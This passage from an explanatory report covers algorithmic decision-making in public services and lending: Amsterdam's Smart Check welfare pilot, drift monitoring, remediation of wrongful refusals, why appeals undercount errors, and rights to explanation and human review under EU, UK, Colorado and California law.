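A sample with no errors can still hide a serious problem for a small group. If only 30 of the 300 people sampled are disabled, the error rate among disabled people could still be as high as almost 10%. The calculation also assumes that staff notice every error in the cases they check. If they notice only 60% of errors, the overall error rate could be as high as about 1.7% even if they find none in the sample of 300.

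The sample provides no evidence about cases unlike those in it, so the city has to check again whenever it extends the system to new people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, in stages and then stopped it. Caseworkers normally make this choice. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

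The records are unusually good because the city gave journalists the code and ran their tests on data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

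#### The test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

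The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city told the public in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

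#### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the register from April to July.) The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed: women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

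In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

#### The dispute over what it showed

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Lighthouse Reports found some support for his view, because the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A score means something different when the mix of cases changes this much:

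real odds = odds according to the score × (odds in the real population ÷ odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, the odds for a real application with that score are 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of roughly 9%. The model would then have flagged many people with little reason. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

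The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, and the difference would be statistically significant. If the rates were 10% and 12.2%, the rate for women would still be 22% higher, but the difference would not be significant.

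The accounts also disagree about whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with earlier results. Leaving a random half of the applications with caseworkers would have let the city compare the two during the pilot.

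Other critics thought no amount of tuning would be enough. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the project. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting bias against one group would not protect others. The data support his warning, because the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children.

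Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, since it meant going back to relying on caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. His objection is fair. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

The pilot worked as a staged test should, exposing a problem after 1,600 applications, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The researcher Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. If so, some applicants will always be harmed before discrimination is found, which is a strong reason to keep the first live stage small. The pilot doesn't show whether a better model could have done better than the caseworkers.

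### What to monitor after launch

A system that passes every stage can still get worse later. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or accuracy that makes earlier tests unreliable. The city could watch six things:

| What to watch | Possible sign of trouble | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Twice as many claims arrive without payslips | The city redesigned its form |
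| Outcomes | Suspensions rise from 6% to 9% of claims | Seasonal jobs have ended |
| Overrides | One office reverses twice as many suspensions as before | New staff are still learning |
| Complaints | Several people mention sick pay in the same week | A newspaper wrote about sick pay |
| Group differences | The impact ratio for older women falls from 0.92 to 0.81 | The month had very few cases |
| Supplier updates | The score for an unchanged test case moves | The supplier changed the scale and adjusted the threshold to match |

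Someone has to investigate each sign before deciding it is harmless. A useful first step is to run the same 50 saved claims through the system every night. If their results change, the software has probably changed. If they stay the same while suspensions rise, the claimants or their data have probably changed. With a language model, the city has to allow for normal variation between runs.

Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index. The analyst divides applicants into bands and, for each band, calculates:

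(share now − share at launch) × ln(share now ÷ share at launch)

The index is the sum of the results. Suppose 70% of claimants had steady wages at launch, 20% had irregular wages and 10% had sick pay, and the shares are now 50%, 25% and 25%. The three results are 0.07, 0.01 and 0.14, which add up to 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the shares are stable and one above 0.25 means they have shifted a lot. This index is close to the upper threshold, so the city should look into the change.

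The index can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. If employers start reporting sick pay to the payroll register a month late, a mismatch that used to suggest undeclared income may now reflect only the delay, even though the data look much the same. To find this kind of drift, staff have to keep rechecking decisions against the original documents. They should compare the results with those at launch, because an error rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a week will barely show from one week to the next but adds up to about five points in a year.

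Monitoring differences between groups may require sensitive data. In July 2026 the EU widened the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Organisations may use it only when strictly necessary and must consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first.

### What delay costs

Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a fault adds 2 percentage points to its error rate. Each day, 20 more people get a wrong decision. The fault will have harmed 140 people if the agency stops it after 7 days, and 6,000 if the agency stops it after 300.

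Regular rechecks can shorten the delay. If the agency's normal error rate is 2%, staff who recheck 300 random decisions a week will find about 6 errors. With the fault, they will find about 12. The agency could investigate whenever they find 11 or more:

| Rechecks a week | Errors that trigger an investigation | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the fault in one week | Within three weeks |
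|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | About 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 300 | 11 | About 2 | 66% | 96% |

At 10 minutes each, 300 rechecks take 50 hours a week. An annual review of the same quality would take far less time, but the fault could go unnoticed for most of a year. APRA found that few of the financial firms it examined monitored their models continuously, and it saw little evidence of contract terms covering model updates.

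#### Two lenders

ASIC contrasts two lenders that used models to predict which borrowers would default. An outside supplier recalibrated the scores of the first lender's model. The lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change, so it couldn't tell whether the new scores had led it to wrongly refuse anyone.

The second lender noticed unexpected scores in its routine weekly monitoring. It traced and addressed the cause, then looked for affected customers, which the first lender had not done, and found none. The two lenders' faults may have differed greatly in size, so the comparison can't show how much harm weekly checks prevent.

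Other firms in ASIC's review mainly monitored business results, such as losses. One responded to unexpected outputs by adjusting the model's thresholds until the results were back within its risk limits, without looking for the cause or checking the effect on customers. Another found that its model underestimated the risk of one group of customers and changed the settings, which raised the prices it offered them. It kept using the new outputs even though it acknowledged that some people in the group might qualify for a lower price. In both cases, the firm's business results could look good even if errors were harming customers.

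### Correcting wrong decisions

Suppose the agency finds the fault only after 300 days. By then it has made 300,000 decisions, including 90,000 refusals, and the fault has harmed about 6,000 people.

An agency that finds an error should first stop the harm, by sending new refusals to caseworkers or returning to the last version that worked. It can do this before it understands the cause. Staff should also save the faulty version and its logs, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of who was affected.

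To find those people, the agency can run all 90,000 refusals through the corrected system, using the information it held at the time. If 7,500 results change, caseworkers can check them in 1,250 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with 15,000 hours for all the refusals. The agency can't narrow the review this way if it didn't save the original inputs and the system version for each decision.

The corrected system may miss some people, so caseworkers also recheck 300 of the 82,500 refusals that did not change. Even if they find no errors, up to 1% of the 82,500, or about 825 people, could still have been refused wrongly. The search also misses anyone who gave up before the agency made a decision, so the agency can write to people who left an application unfinished during the 300 days and invite them to resume it.

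The agency should then reverse the wrong decisions without waiting for people to apply. A letter asking 6,000 people to fill in a form will miss those who have moved, are ill or no longer trust the agency. The correction also has to reach every system that the inventory lists as receiving the result.

Paying the missing money rarely repairs all the damage. Someone whose benefit stopped for four months may have paid overdraft fees or borrowed at high interest. The agency could pay everyone the arrears, interest and a fixed sum for distress, and let people with larger losses claim more. This would overpay some people, but asking everyone to prove their losses would delay payment and deter many from claiming. An employer can't give a wrongly rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds, though it can offer an interview for the next vacancy.

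The same fault may exist in other systems. On the day it finds the fault, the agency should search its inventory for systems with the same model, supplier, rule or data source, and run a few of the wrongly decided cases through each. It should also ask the supplier to warn other customers. After the repair, the agency should add the same cases to the shared test set so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

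### Why appeals undercount errors

An organisation can receive few appeals and still make many wrong decisions, yet some organisations treat a low number of appeals as evidence that their decisions are right. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those wrongly refused and 1% of those rightly refused appeal, the agency receives 140 appeals, 50 of them from people it wrongly refused. If the appeal body reverses 40 of those 50 refusals and none of the others, 960 wrong refusals still stand.

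| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals that are wrong | 10% |
| Refusals that people appeal | 1.4% |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 0.4% |
| Appeals that succeed | 29% |

None of the last three figures comes close to the true error rate. They may also look worse if the agency writes clearer refusal letters, because more people will appeal, even though its decisions are no less accurate.

People may not appeal because they miss the deadline, lack help, don't know that AI was involved or assume that the computer must be right. A study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* also found that a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

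An agency has to estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. Appeals are more useful for finding faults than for estimating the error rate. Whenever one succeeds, staff should ask whether the same error could have affected others and search for similar cases. The Australian government didn't do this after Terry Carney's ruling against income averaging in 2017, and Robodebt continued for more than two years.

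### Rights to notice, explanation and human review

The law gives people some ways to challenge decisions that involve AI. Several of these rights have changed in 2026 or will start soon.

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Information about the logic involved | Yes, for many solely automated decisions | In force |
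| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right to a new decision by a person | Notice from 2 December 2027; start of the right to explanation unclear |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes, for solely automated decisions | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Before use | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Where commercially reasonable | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
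| California privacy regulations | Before use | On request | In some cases, as an alternative to opting out | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the article also applies when a human took part in the decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if a supplier built the system.

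It is unclear when this right begins. The Act started to apply generally on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) did not change Article 86, but it postponed other rules to 2 December 2027, including those that define the listed high-risk systems. Most people therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 yet, though a court could read these provisions differently.

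The GDPR may change too. According to DLA Piper, a separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still going through the EU's legislative process in the summer of 2026.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain now generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards, after previously prohibiting them with narrow exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The change does not apply to earlier decisions. Stricter rules remain for special categories of data such as health, according to Slaughter and May, so a disability benefit decision may have to meet a higher standard than a decision on a phone contract.

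The Data (Use and Access) Act has required organisations to have a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

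#### Colorado and California

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law.

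*Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) lists the new law's main requirements as notice before use, an explanation of adverse outcomes within 30 days and a path to meaningful human review where this is commercially reasonable. The last condition could matter most for people refused something small, because a company may argue that a review costs more than the decision is worth. Health providers, insurers and lenders have special arrangements, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law also voids contract clauses that would make one company cover the cost of another's discriminatory use of automated decisions, so organisations should check their supplier contracts.

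California's regulations, as approved in September 2025, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. They require businesses to give notice before use, information on request and a way to opt out. In some cases, instead of an opt-out, a business can offer an appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision.

An organisation that works in several of these places could use one standard refusal letter for all of them. The letter would state what the AI did, the main facts behind the decision, how to correct those facts, and how to reach a person who can change the outcome. Lawyers would still need to check local deadlines and exceptions.
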